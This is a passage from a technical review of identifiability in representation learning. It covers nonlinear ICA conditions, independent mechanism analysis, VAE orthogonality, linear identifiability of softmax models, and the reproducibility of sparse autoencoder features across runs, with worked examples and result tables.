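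*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) proves that some folded decoders are still identifiable, without requiring them to be continuous. The results cover piecewise-linear decoders with as many measurements as latents. The proof treats indeterminacies as symmetries and breaks them with three conditions. One is that each piece of the decoder has an edge in the data where it alone starts or stops contributing. The function $|z|$ fails this condition because its two pieces, $z$ and $-z$, both start at zero. If we change the second piece to $0.5-z$ for negative $z$, the decoder has a jump, and data between 0 and 0.5 can come only from the first piece. The first piece then has its own edge at 0, and the second has its own at 0.5.

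Wu also requires that no two combinations of a piece and a cluster produce the same Gaussian in the data. If the second piece were $1-z$, this condition would fail because the clusters at 3 and $-2$ would both produce a Gaussian centred at 3. Finally, the identity must be the only affine map that leaves the mixture unchanged. A single Gaussian fails because we can rotate it without changing it, but two clusters are generally enough for any number of latents, whereas iVAE needs more observed values of its additional variable as the number of latents grows.

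With the piece $0.5-z$, the clusters at $-2$, $-1$ and 3 meet all three conditions, so the latent distribution and the decoder are both determined up to an affine map. The result of Kivva and colleagues already covers the latent distribution, but not the decoder. However, we can't always recover the latent behind an individual observation. An observation of 2 could come from $z=2$ or $z=-1.5$, and the model can only give the probability of each.

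These conditions are hard to check. The ones about the edges and the symmetry of the mixture concern the true process, and noise blurs the edges in real data. Real data also usually have many more measurements than latents.

### Jacobians with orthogonal columns

PCA relies on orthogonal directions. The counterpart of a direction in a nonlinear decoder is a column of the Jacobian, $\partial f/\partial z_i$, which describes how the measurements respond to a small change in one latent. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) requires these columns to be orthogonal at every point. The motivating example is a set of microphones recording several people at a party. The speakers do not coordinate their positions, so their voices should affect the recordings in unrelated directions, and unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal.

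For equal numbers of latents and measurements, they measure violations by

$$c=\sum_i\log\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\right\|-\log|\det J|,$$

which is zero if the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise. For example, suppose the measurements are a point's horizontal and vertical coordinates, and the latents are its distance $r$ from the origin and its angle $\theta$. The columns are $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ and $(-r\sin\theta,r\cos\theta)$, which are orthogonal everywhere. The latents $r+\theta$ and $r-\theta$ describe the same point, but for them $c=\log\frac{1+r^2}{2r}$, or 0.51 at $r=3$.

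The condition rules out two of the constructions that make nonlinear ICA fail. In Darmois's construction, which we illustrated with age and height percentiles, the first measurement depends only on the first latent, so the Jacobian is triangular. A triangular matrix with orthogonal columns must be diagonal, so each measurement would depend on a single latent. The measurements would then be independent, but age and height are not. The other construction converts the latents to Gaussians, rotates them and converts them back, as Locatello and colleagues did. Gresele and colleagues rule it out for decoders that preserve angles, except for special rotations, as long as at least one latent is non-Gaussian.

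This is not a general identifiability theorem. If the horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, then $r$ and $\theta$ are also independent. The coordinates and the pair $(r,\theta)$ are then both independent latents with orthogonal columns, so the condition doesn't rule out either pair.

Gresele and colleagues generated data from 1,000 random two-dimensional decoders that satisfied the condition, and every Darmois solution they learned from the data had a $c$ well above zero. Penalising $c$ while training models with five and seven latents increased the MCC, and most models still fitted the data well. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to data with more measurements than latents, where the condition still avoids several sources of non-identifiability.

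### The implicit restriction in variational autoencoders

In a linear VAE, an encoder that treats the latents as independent given the input favours decoders with orthogonal columns. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, show that a similar effect occurs in nonlinear VAEs. The encoder adds independent noise with variance $\sigma_i^2$ to each latent, and if $c_i$ are the columns of the decoder's Jacobian, the noise adds about

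$$\sigma_1^2\|c_1\|^2+\sigma_2^2\|c_2\|^2$$

to the reconstruction error of a model with two latents. Training can't simply remove the noise, because the loss also penalises small variances. For informative latents, this penalty depends mainly on the product $\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2$. If we fix the product at 1, the lowest possible error is $2\|c_1\|\|c_2\|$, which the network reaches by putting less noise on the latent with the longer column.

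Rotating the latents changes the lengths of the columns but not the area of the parallelogram they span. The product of the lengths is never less than this area, and equals it only when the columns are orthogonal. For example, the columns $(4,-3,5)$ and $(1,1,-1)$ have squared lengths 50 and 3, so the error is 24.5. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the error to 52.4. The best rotation, of about 5 degrees, makes the columns orthogonal and lowers the error to 23.2. Gresele and colleagues penalise the logarithm of the ratio of the product to the area, here extended to more measurements than latents. VAEs therefore discourage this violation of orthogonality without an explicit penalty.

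As in PCA, latents that affect the measurements equally strongly can still be rotated. The proof also optimises the rotation separately at each data point, but a real network may be unable to make the columns orthogonal at every point at once.

Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by giving some encoders a full covariance matrix, which removes the preference for orthogonality. They measured how far each decoder was from orthogonality and how well its latents matched the known factors, on a scale from 0 to 1.

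| | Diagonal covariance | Full covariance | Plain autoencoder | Random decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, distance from orthogonality | 0.76 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.86 |
| dSprites, match with the true factors | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 | – |
| Nonlinear synthetic data, distance from orthogonality | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Nonlinear synthetic data, match with the true factors | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 | – |
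| MNIST, distance from orthogonality | 1.59 | 1.93 | 1.83 | 2.11 |

Using a full covariance matrix removed most of the effect, which supports the explanation. But even the diagonal version was far from orthogonal on MNIST, and its latents poorly matched the true factors of dSprites.

A user can easily compute the Jacobian of a trained decoder and check whether its columns are orthogonal. In a VAE, though, orthogonal columns are weak evidence about the process that generated the data, because the encoder's diagonal covariance encourages them regardless of the data.

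## Representations that agree up to a linear map

So far, we have identified latents by restricting the network's parameters or the latents' distribution. Some researchers consider these restrictions unnecessary for many purposes, because ordinarily trained networks already learn the same representations up to a simple transformation. If the representations from two training runs differ only by a linear map, we can interpret the properties that every linear map preserves and ignore the rest.

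### Softmax models

The best-known theorem of this kind covers classifiers and language models that end in a softmax. Such a model computes latents $z=f(x)$ with a deep network, stores a vector $w_y$ for each class or token $y$, and predicts

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_y^\top z)}{\sum_k\exp(w_k^\top z)}.$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two such models always give the same probabilities, a linear map relates their latents. To see why, choose a reference class 0 and subtract its log-probability from that of class $y$. The denominators cancel, which leaves

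$$\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(0\mid x)=(w_y-w_0)^\top z.$$

With $M$ latents, we stack $M$ of these equations. If the vectors $w_y-w_0$ are the rows of a matrix $D$ and $\ell(x)$ contains the left-hand sides, then $\ell(x)=Dz$. The second model has the same probabilities, so $\ell(x)=D'z'$ and

$$z'=D'^{-1}Dz.$$

The argument requires $D$ and $D'$ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. With $M$ latents, there must be at least $M+1$ classes, and their vectors must differ in $M$ independent directions. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 latents and about 50,000 tokens, so it has more than enough classes. A classifier with ten classes can satisfy the condition only if it has nine latents or fewer.

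Suppose a model has two latents and three classes, with $w_0=(0,0)$, $w_1=(1,0)$ and $w_2=(0,1)$. Another model has $w_0'=(0,0)$, $w_1'=(1,1)$ and $w_2'=(0,2)$. If the two models make the same predictions, then $z_1'=z_1-\tfrac12z_2$ and $z_2'=\tfrac12z_2$. If we drop the third class, the first model's predictions no longer depend on $z_2$, so $z_2$ could be any function of the input.

The network that computes the latents can be arbitrarily complex. The theorem depends on the final layer being linear, because such a layer can undo only linear changes to the latents. A deep decoder can undo nonlinear changes as well.

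Many classifiers also add a bias to each class's score. The stacked equations become $\ell(x)=Dz+d$, where $d$ contains the differences between the biases, and

$$z'=D'^{-1}(Dz+d-d').$$

If the model has output biases, the latents agree only up to an affine map, because the biases can compensate for a constant shift, as the decoder biases of a linear autoencoder do. Roeder and colleagues treat the bias as a weight on an extra latent that always equals 1, which gives the same result.

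A linear map preserves everything a linear classifier can extract from the latents. If the weights $v$ on $z$ detect French text, then the weights $A^{-\top}v$ on $z'=Az$ give the same scores. But a linear map can change angles. In the example, the latent vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular in the first model, but their counterparts in the second, $(1,0)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$, have a cosine similarity of $-0.71$. A researcher who compares inputs by cosine similarity could therefore reach different conclusions from two models with identical predictions.

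In 2020, Roeder and colleagues also tested how close real training came to this ideal. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear combinations of two sets of latents that correlate best with each other. The mean of these correlations is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the two sets. In a simulation with 18 classes and two latents, the mean correlation between two networks with different starting weights came close to 1 after about 4,000 training steps. In networks trained to match patches from the top and bottom halves of the same photograph, the latents became more similar with more training, data and hidden units.

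Their largest test compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last hidden layers correlated much more strongly than three earlier layers, which fits a theorem that covers only the last layer. But models of different sizes don't make identical predictions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to this comparison.

### Nearly equal predictions

In practice, two trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that models with nearly equal predictions can have latents that are far from linearly related.

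The difficulty comes from unlikely classes. Suppose that for a photograph of a cat, one classifier's log-probability for "dog" is 10 below its log-probability for "cat", and its log-probability for "ship" is 20 below. Another classifier has these two values swapped. Both assign "cat" a probability above 99.99%, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only 0.0005. But in the proof above, we calculate the latents from these log-probability differences, and each one differs by 10 between the two classifiers. If the classifiers agree on photographs of dogs and ships, no single linear map can relate their latents.

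Nielsen and colleagues turn this into a general construction. They group the latents into one cluster per class, then build a second model by swapping the positions of some clusters, along with their class vectors. Lengthening the class vectors then makes both models more confident without moving the latents. In a simulation, as the length grew from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

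If each training input has a single label, the same construction gives models with arbitrarily small training loss and very different latents. The loss then approaches zero only as the scores grow without limit, so no network reaches the optimum.

They also retrained an image classifier with two latents on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This is a weaker demonstration than the theorem because the divergence between the runs' predictions was not small (about 1.1). Two latents for ten classes also leave little room for a consistent arrangement.

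Latents do agree when the models' predictions are close by a stricter measure. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on how much the difference between two models' rescaled log-probabilities varies across inputs and classes, so that improbable classes count as much as probable ones. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of the latents, on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement, is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of latents. The bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, or 0.00065 for 768 latents. The two CIFAR-10 runs were about 1.55 apart by this distance.

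Wider networks seem to agree more anyway. In simulations with 20 random seeds per setting, among networks with accuracy above 90%, those with layers of 256 neurons had closer predictions by this measure and more similar latents than those with layers of 16. Since small networks with similar accuracy agreed less, the way wide networks learn probably explains this agreement better than the identifiability theorem does.

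### Distances that do not depend on the coordinates

Without further restrictions, the latent representations of generative models with nonlinear decoders are not identifiable even up to a linear map. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* therefore leaves the coordinates undetermined and looks for relations between latent vectors that are the same in every optimal model.

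Suppose one network's only latent is the width of a dot and another's is the cube of the width. Dots of width 1, 2 and 3 are equally spaced in the first network, but 7 and 19 units apart in the second. If we move gradually from width 1 to width 2, however, both decoders produce the same sequence of pictures. We can therefore measure how much the pictures change along the way, instead of how much the latent changes. For a path $z(t)$, this length is

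$$\int\|J(z(t))\,\dot z(t)\|\,dt,$$

where $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian. The length of the shortest path between two latent vectors is their geodesic distance.

Any two optimal decoders satisfy $f_b(m(z))=f_a(z)$, where $m$ is the indeterminacy transformation between them. A latent path and its transformed version therefore decode to the same path in data space, and have the same length when measured there. Angles and volumes measured in data space are also identifiable. Straight-line distances between latent vectors are identifiable only if the surface the decoder produces has no curvature.

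The proof assumes that the decoders are smooth and injective, that their Jacobians have full rank, and that they all produce the same set of outputs. In one experiment, the researchers trained 30 models from different starting weights and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. They used an injective decoder with two latents for handwritten digits, and an ordinary VAE with 64 latents for photographs of faces. On both data sets, the geodesic distances varied significantly less between runs than the straight-line distances, although the VAE's decoder is not guaranteed to be injective.

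The user still has to choose how to measure changes in the data, and the latent distances depend on that choice. For example, two photographs that differ by a slight shift can be far apart when compared pixel by pixel. An identifiable distance also isn't necessarily useful. A distance that equals 1 for any two different latent vectors is identifiable in every model, but doesn't measure how similar they are. And since the method doesn't fix coordinates, it can't separate the latents into individual factors.

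### Intermediate layers

If a decoder preserves distances, the straight-line and geodesic distances are the same, and the representations from two optimal runs can differ only by a rigid map, which combines rotations, reflections and shifts. Nelson and colleagues prove an approximate version of this for any hidden layer. They call the layers up to the chosen one the encoder $f$ and the remaining layers the decoder $g$, and assume that all optimal runs compute the same outputs $g(f(x))$. This assumption holds, for example, when training minimises the squared error and the network is flexible enough to output the conditional mean.

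Suppose the decoder changes the distance between nearby latent vectors by at most a factor of $1+L$ in either direction. Then the latents of two runs agree up to a rigid map, with an error of at most

$$\epsilon=c\sqrt{2L+L^2},$$

where $c$ does not depend on the decoder. The map from one run's latents to the other's is $g'^{-1}\circ g$. It nearly preserves distances because both decoders do, and a map that nearly preserves distances must be close to a rigid one.

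The error bound shrinks slowly as the distortion falls, because of the square root. A distortion of 10% allows an error of $0.46c$, and one of 1% still allows $0.14c$. Measuring the worst distortion of a large network is also difficult. Nelson and colleagues argue that common training techniques keep it small by pushing the stretching factors of a network's Jacobian towards one.

They tested the prediction on small autoencoders for handwritten digits. The three-layer decoders used a leaky ReLU that multiplies negative values by $\alpha$, which limited the distortion to $1/\alpha^3$. Pairs of runs agreed better after rigid alignment when the measured distortion was lower.

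For pretrained models, the best map of each type was fitted between two independent runs. The table gives the average remaining error as a fraction of the latent space's diameter.

| Model | Reordering | Rigid map with scaling | Linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

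For the masked autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of its input, a general linear map left only a third of the error that a rigid map did. This suggests that its decoders stretch some directions more than others. For the other two models, even the best linear map left an error of more than a tenth of the diameter. These runs are clearly related, but they are only roughly the same up to a linear map.

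### ICA after training

The last column of the table shows the results of applying whitening and ICA to each run separately, without using the other run to find the rotation. Nelson and colleagues prove that if two runs agree up to a linear map with error $\epsilon$, and ICA converges well, then their ICA components agree up to a signed permutation with error at most $K\epsilon+K'\epsilon^2$. The constants $K$ and $K'$ depend on the covariance of the latents and on how ICA measures non-Gaussianity.

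The best rigid map improves on reordering, and ICA achieved 25% of that improvement for Pythia, 59% for the masked autoencoder and 40% for ResNet-18. ICA therefore removes some of the rotation between runs, but individual components still match only loosely.

The theorem extends to recovering the true factors if reconstruction is perfect, the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and the process that generates data from them nearly preserves distances. Rendering a white square at different positions on a black background is a simple example of such a process. A small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square starts, so equal steps change the image by equal amounts. If the square's size also varies, this no longer holds exactly, because moving a larger square changes more pixels.

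Nelson and colleagues tested this on four image data sets with known factors, using a plain autoencoder followed by ICA. Without ICA, the average score for how well each latent encoded only one factor was 0.39 out of 1. ICA raised it to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best of three methods designed for disentanglement. On MPI3D, which contains photographs of a real robot arm, one of these methods scored higher than ICA (0.51 against 0.44). They varied only the autoencoder's weight decay, but they followed the earlier study's protocol and used the known factors to choose its value, which a user without labels couldn't do.

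Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. Biologists want to know whether switching off a gene changes the cells, but images from different experimental plates also differ for technical reasons. The researchers trained a classifier based on decision trees to tell altered cells from controls on 80% of the plates and tested it on the other 20%. For the gene EIF3H, the score (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.682 with the original latents, 0.724 after whitening and 0.749 after ICA.

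A random rotation of the whitened latents gave 0.725. The rotated latents contain the same information as the ICA components, so the difference must come from the choice of axes. Decision trees are sensitive to that choice because they split on one latent at a time. Across the six genes in the main comparison, ICA beat the random rotation by 0.023 to 0.043 and whitening alone by 0.004 to 0.025. The axes found by ICA are therefore useful for predicting on new plates, though this doesn't show that any of them corresponds to a particular biological process.

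### Non-negative activations

A modeller can also remove the rotation during training by forbidding negative latents. The autoencoders for mutational signatures forbid negative weights instead. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) study a linear autoencoder with biases and non-negative latents. It must reconstruct the data perfectly while minimising the mean square of its latents plus an L2 penalty on its weights.

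Suppose the data are a rotation of two independent sources, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each uniform on $[-1,1]$. A latent that represents $s_1$ needs a bias of 1 to stay non-negative, so its mean square is $\tfrac13+1=1.33$. A latent that represents $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ needs a bias of $\sqrt2$, because the mixture can fall to $-\sqrt2$, so its mean square is $\tfrac13+2=2.33$. Rotating the latents doesn't change the weight penalty, so the smaller mean square favors keeping the sources separate. If the points $(s_1,s_2)$ filled a diamond instead of a square, the mixtures would have the smaller mean square, and the network would learn those.

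Dorrell and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for the network to recover the sources up to scale and a constant shift. The region that the sources span must contain a certain ellipse, similar to the circle in the scattering condition for NMF. The ellipse also depends on how the data mix the sources. If two sources affect the measurements in similar ways, the weight penalty can make the network mix sources it would otherwise separate, or separate sources it would otherwise mix. Checking the condition requires knowing the sources and how the data mix them.

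The same reasoning has been applied to neuroscience, where researchers often interpret a neuron through its tuning curve, which describes how its activity varies with, for example, the animal's position. Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe showed in 2025 that linear networks that compute the same function can have completely unrelated patterns of similarity between inputs, but that regularisation makes these patterns unique. Dorrell and colleagues extend this argument to a larger family of models, in which penalties on activity and weights make the patterns far less arbitrary. With enough neurons, many of these training problems become convex when written in terms of the dot products between activity vectors, so every local optimum is global.

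Two populations with the same dot products can differ only by a rotation or reflection, and requiring activity to be non-negative limits the possible rotations and reflections further. Suppose that only the first of two neurons is active for some stimuli, and only the second for others. Any rotation then makes one neuron's activity negative for some stimuli. But if the ratio of their activities stays between 1:2 and 2:1, we can rotate them by up to about 27 degrees either way without making either negative.

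For larger populations, Dorrell and colleagues prove that only the order of the neurons remains free if the region spanned by the responses contains an ellipse that is centred on the average response and touches every axis (with a technical requirement about where the region and the ellipse meet). Two neurons satisfy this condition if they fire in well-separated places, but may not if those places overlap heavily. Two grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced positions, satisfy it if they come from different groups, unless one cell's spatial frequency is close to an integer multiple of the other's. Researchers can check the condition on recorded activity, at least for small populations, but using it to defend an interpretation requires assuming that the brain's code is optimal.

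### An energy penalty in nonlinear networks

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, extend the idea to nonlinear classifiers. They assume that a nonlinear invertible process turns the true variables $u$ into the inputs, and that the label probabilities are a softmax of $W^*u$. The rank $n'$ of $W^*$ (after centring its columns) is the number of independent directions in $u$ that affect the labels. If a network has at least $n'$ neurons in its last hidden layer, they prove that every optimal solution has the form

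$$z=Au+\nu(u),$$

where the output layer ignores $\nu$. The proof is essentially the log-probability argument above, with the true process taking the place of the second model. This turns a statistical result into a structural one, but only because the theorem assumes that the labels really arise in this way.

The variables can be separated by requiring the activations to be non-negative and choosing the solution with the lowest energy, $E\|z\|^2$. The theorem assumes that there are as many neurons as variables, and that the variables are non-negative, independent and exponentially distributed within each class. It also fixes the total variance of the activations within classes, since the network could otherwise reduce the energy by shrinking $z$ and enlarging the output weights.

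This example uses two variables with mean one and leaves out the differences between classes. The table compares three matrices $A$ that give the activations the same total variance.

| Activations | Energy |
|---|---|
| $u_1$ and $u_2$ | 4 |
| $0.8u_1+0.6u_2$ and $0.6u_1+0.8u_2$ | 5.92 |
| $0.8u_1-0.6u_2$ and $0.6u_1+0.8u_2$ | 4 |

Mixing with positive weights increases the energy because both variables have positive means. The rotation in the last row does not increase the energy, but it makes the first neuron negative whenever $u_2$ is large enough, so the non-negativity constraint rules it out. In general, the energy exceeds its minimum by a sum of products $A_{ji}A_{jk}$ with positive coefficients. This sum is zero only if each neuron responds to a single variable.

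In simulations with five variables and 100 classes, ReLU networks quickly learned a linear transformation of the variables but were slow to separate them. Weight decay helped considerably. Each row of the table covers ten runs of one million updates.

| Weight decay | Runs that reached an MCC of 0.90 | Median final MCC | Median updates to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.878 | 640,000 |
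| 0.003 | 7 | 0.946 | 569,000 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.993 | 297,000 |
| 0.03 | 10 | 0.987 | 133,500 |

(The last column counts only the runs that reached 0.90.) Weight decay penalises weights, not activations, so this doesn't test the theorem's energy penalty directly. Weight decay may also matter more than keeping the activations non-negative. With a weight decay of 0.03, a linear output layer that allowed negative activations reached an average MCC of 0.968, whereas a ReLU layer without weight decay averaged 0.829.

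Zhou and Klindt then broke the theorem's assumptions one at a time. Correlated variables did little harm, but variables with random signs could not be separated, and the MCC fell to 0.05. Biases also turned out to matter. If the variables have rates $\lambda_i(y)$ in class $y$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(y\mid u)=\sum_i\log\lambda_i(y)-\sum_i\lambda_i(y)\,u_i+\text{constant},$$

where the constant is the same for every class. The theorem assumes that the first sum is also the same for every class, so that the output layer needs no biases. When it varied strongly, a bias-free output layer reduced the MCC to 0.66, while one with biases kept it at 0.96. Without biases, the network had to distort its latents to represent the missing constants.

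The true variables behind real data are unknown, so the evidence is indirect. If networks recover the same variables, a neuron that is easy to interpret should have a close match in other networks. Interpretability and closeness of match were correlated for all twelve ordered pairs of four vision models, and more weakly for three language models. For neurons from two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, neither statistically significant. Prominent features of the images could also explain the clearer results, by producing both interpretable neurons and close matches.

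### Too few neurons

Zhou and Klindt prove that with fewer than $n'$ neurons, the best encoder is generally nonlinear in the true variables. A linear encoder with so few neurons must ignore at least one direction that affects the labels, so it makes the same prediction for inputs with different label probabilities. A nonlinear encoder can reduce the loss by adjusting its activations for some of those inputs.

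They checked this with eight variables and between two and ten neurons. With fewer than eight neurons, nonlinear encoders always predicted the label probabilities better than linear ones. With eight or more, both types predicted them almost perfectly. The threshold was the same for exponential, Gaussian and spherical variables.

If the labels depend on only a few combinations of many variables, a network can represent those combinations linearly. When few variables are active at once, we may be able to recover the individual variables from the combinations, which is the idea behind sparse autoencoders. In a simulation with 16 variables and eight neurons, an unsupervised sparse method recovered the variables with an MCC of about 0.86 when one was active at a time, and did much worse with two or three.

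## Whether sparsity determines the features

Many interpretability researchers think that a language model layer with several hundred neurons represents thousands of concepts as directions, and that any one token involves only a few dozen of these concepts. If so, sparsity should determine the directions, as in Zhou and Klindt's compressed-sensing theorem. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which writes each vector of hidden-layer values as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary.

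### A TopK sparse autoencoder

One of the most widely used versions is the TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. Its input $x$ is a hidden-layer vector with $d$ entries, and it has $n$ latents, where $n$ is much larger than $d$:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\bigr),\qquad \hat x=Dz+b.$$

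TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The columns of $D$ are the dictionary vectors, or features, and $z$ is the code. Training minimises $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ and keeps every column of $D$ at length one, so we can't double a latent and halve its decoder weights.

The encoder and decoder share the bias $b$. As in a linear autoencoder, the bias saves the network from using an extra latent for the mean, which here would be active for every input. In a linear autoencoder, the bias can also compensate for a constant added to the latents. Sparsity removes this indeterminacy, because adding a constant would turn most of the zeros into non-zero values. Gao and colleagues initialize $b$ at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs.

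Older SAEs use a ReLU and an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the latents. Their encoder also has a second bias that sets a threshold for each latent. TopK makes this threshold unnecessary.

Sparse codes and a low reconstruction error don't guarantee meaningful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large SAE with $k=1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible input.

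### When sparse codes are unique

Take three dictionary vectors in a plane,

$$d_1=(1,0),\qquad d_2=(0,1),\qquad d_3=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1).$$

If each code has one active entry, every data point lies on one of three lines through the origin. We can tell which vector produced each point, and we could even work out the dictionary from the lines. With two active entries, the codes are ambiguous. For example,

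$$(2,1)=2d_1+d_2=d_1+\sqrt2\,d_3.$$

The data can now fill the whole plane, so they no longer reveal the dictionary either.

If two different codes $z$ and $z'$, each with at most $k$ non-zero entries, give the same vector, then $D(z-z')=0$. The difference $z-z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, so some set of at most $2k$ dictionary vectors is linearly dependent. The size of the smallest linearly dependent set is called the spark of the dictionary. In general, then, codes with at most $k$ non-zero entries are unique if the spark is greater than $2k$. In the example, any two vectors are independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3, which is enough for $k=1$ but not for $k=2$.

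In $d$ dimensions, any $d+1$ vectors are dependent, so the condition can hold only if $k\le d/2$. Random dictionaries reach the maximum spark of $d+1$ with probability one, however many vectors they contain. The condition is therefore easy to satisfy, but it says nothing about vectors that are nearly dependent, for which very different codes give almost the same reconstruction. The restricted isometry property rules this out by requiring

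$$(1-\delta)\|v\|^2\le\|Dv\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|v\|^2$$

for every $v$ with at most $2k$ non-zero entries and some $\delta<1$. If two codes both reconstruct $x$ to within $\epsilon$, they then differ by at most $2\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$. Two dictionary vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 force $\delta$ to be at least 0.99, which weakens this bound to $20\epsilon$.

Checking either condition on a real dictionary requires examining impractically many subsets. A faster test uses only the largest absolute cosine similarity $\mu$ between any two dictionary vectors, because the spark is at least $1+1/\mu$. For $k=64$, the test requires $\mu$ to be below $1/127$, or about 0.008. Even random vectors in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.035, so real SAEs cannot pass.

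These conditions concern the codes for a known dictionary, but an SAE also has to learn the dictionary. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem that covers both. If two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition and exactly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of $k$-sparse data, they are the same up to order and scale. The paper argues that the theorem suits TopK SAEs, because exactly $k$ latents are active and training pushes the reconstruction error towards zero.

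The theorem assumes $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ observations, which is 940,800 for 16 latents and $k=3$. In a simulation with these values but only 50,000 observations, TopK SAEs still recovered the dictionary with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. The amount of data may therefore matter less than the other assumptions. SAEs trained on language models never reach zero error, and their loss has many local optima.

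### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, about 30% of the latents were shared. On Pythia-160M, two runs shared 42% of their latents. Even with nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any other.

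Song and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion, mainly because of an average score of 0.80 on Pythia-160M.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Llama 3 8B | Pythia-160M | Pythia-160M |
| Latents | 131,000 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Measure | share of latents that match in both encoder and decoder | same | average cosine of matched decoder vectors |
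| Result | 30% | 42% | 0.80 |

The two measures can differ a lot for the same pair of SAEs. If 70% of the decoder vectors match with a cosine similarity of 0.98 and the rest with 0.35, the average is 0.79, since even poor matches contribute their cosine similarity to it. By Paulo and Belrose's measure, at most 70% of the latents would be shared, and fewer if some of the encoder weights disagreed.

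Song and colleagues' settings also favoured agreement. Their SAE had half as many latents as the one Paulo and Belrose trained on the same model, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs share more features. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Training time can't explain their higher agreement, because longer training increases agreement and they trained on 500 million tokens instead of 8 billion. Still, most of the agreement looks real. About 83% of their matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, and a language model rated the explanations of these pairs 8.3 out of 10 on average for similarity in meaning.

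Agreement also depends on how often a feature is active. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, the average cosine between runs was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common. Having too many latents also lowers agreement. In a simulation with 80 true features and 160 latents, the average cosine was 0.95 with the true dictionary but only 0.77 between runs. Song and colleagues attribute this gap to several latents competing to represent the same true feature. The comparison with the true dictionary also counts only the best 80 latents, while the comparison between runs includes all 160.

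Two features with matching vectors may still affect the language model differently, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also testing whether edits to the two features change the model's output in the same way.

### Unstable features in stable subspaces

We can't tell from two runs whether a feature missing from one of them is rare or appears in every other run. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs, counting a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They also compared several kinds of SAE, all with 16,384 latents.

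| SAE | Average active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

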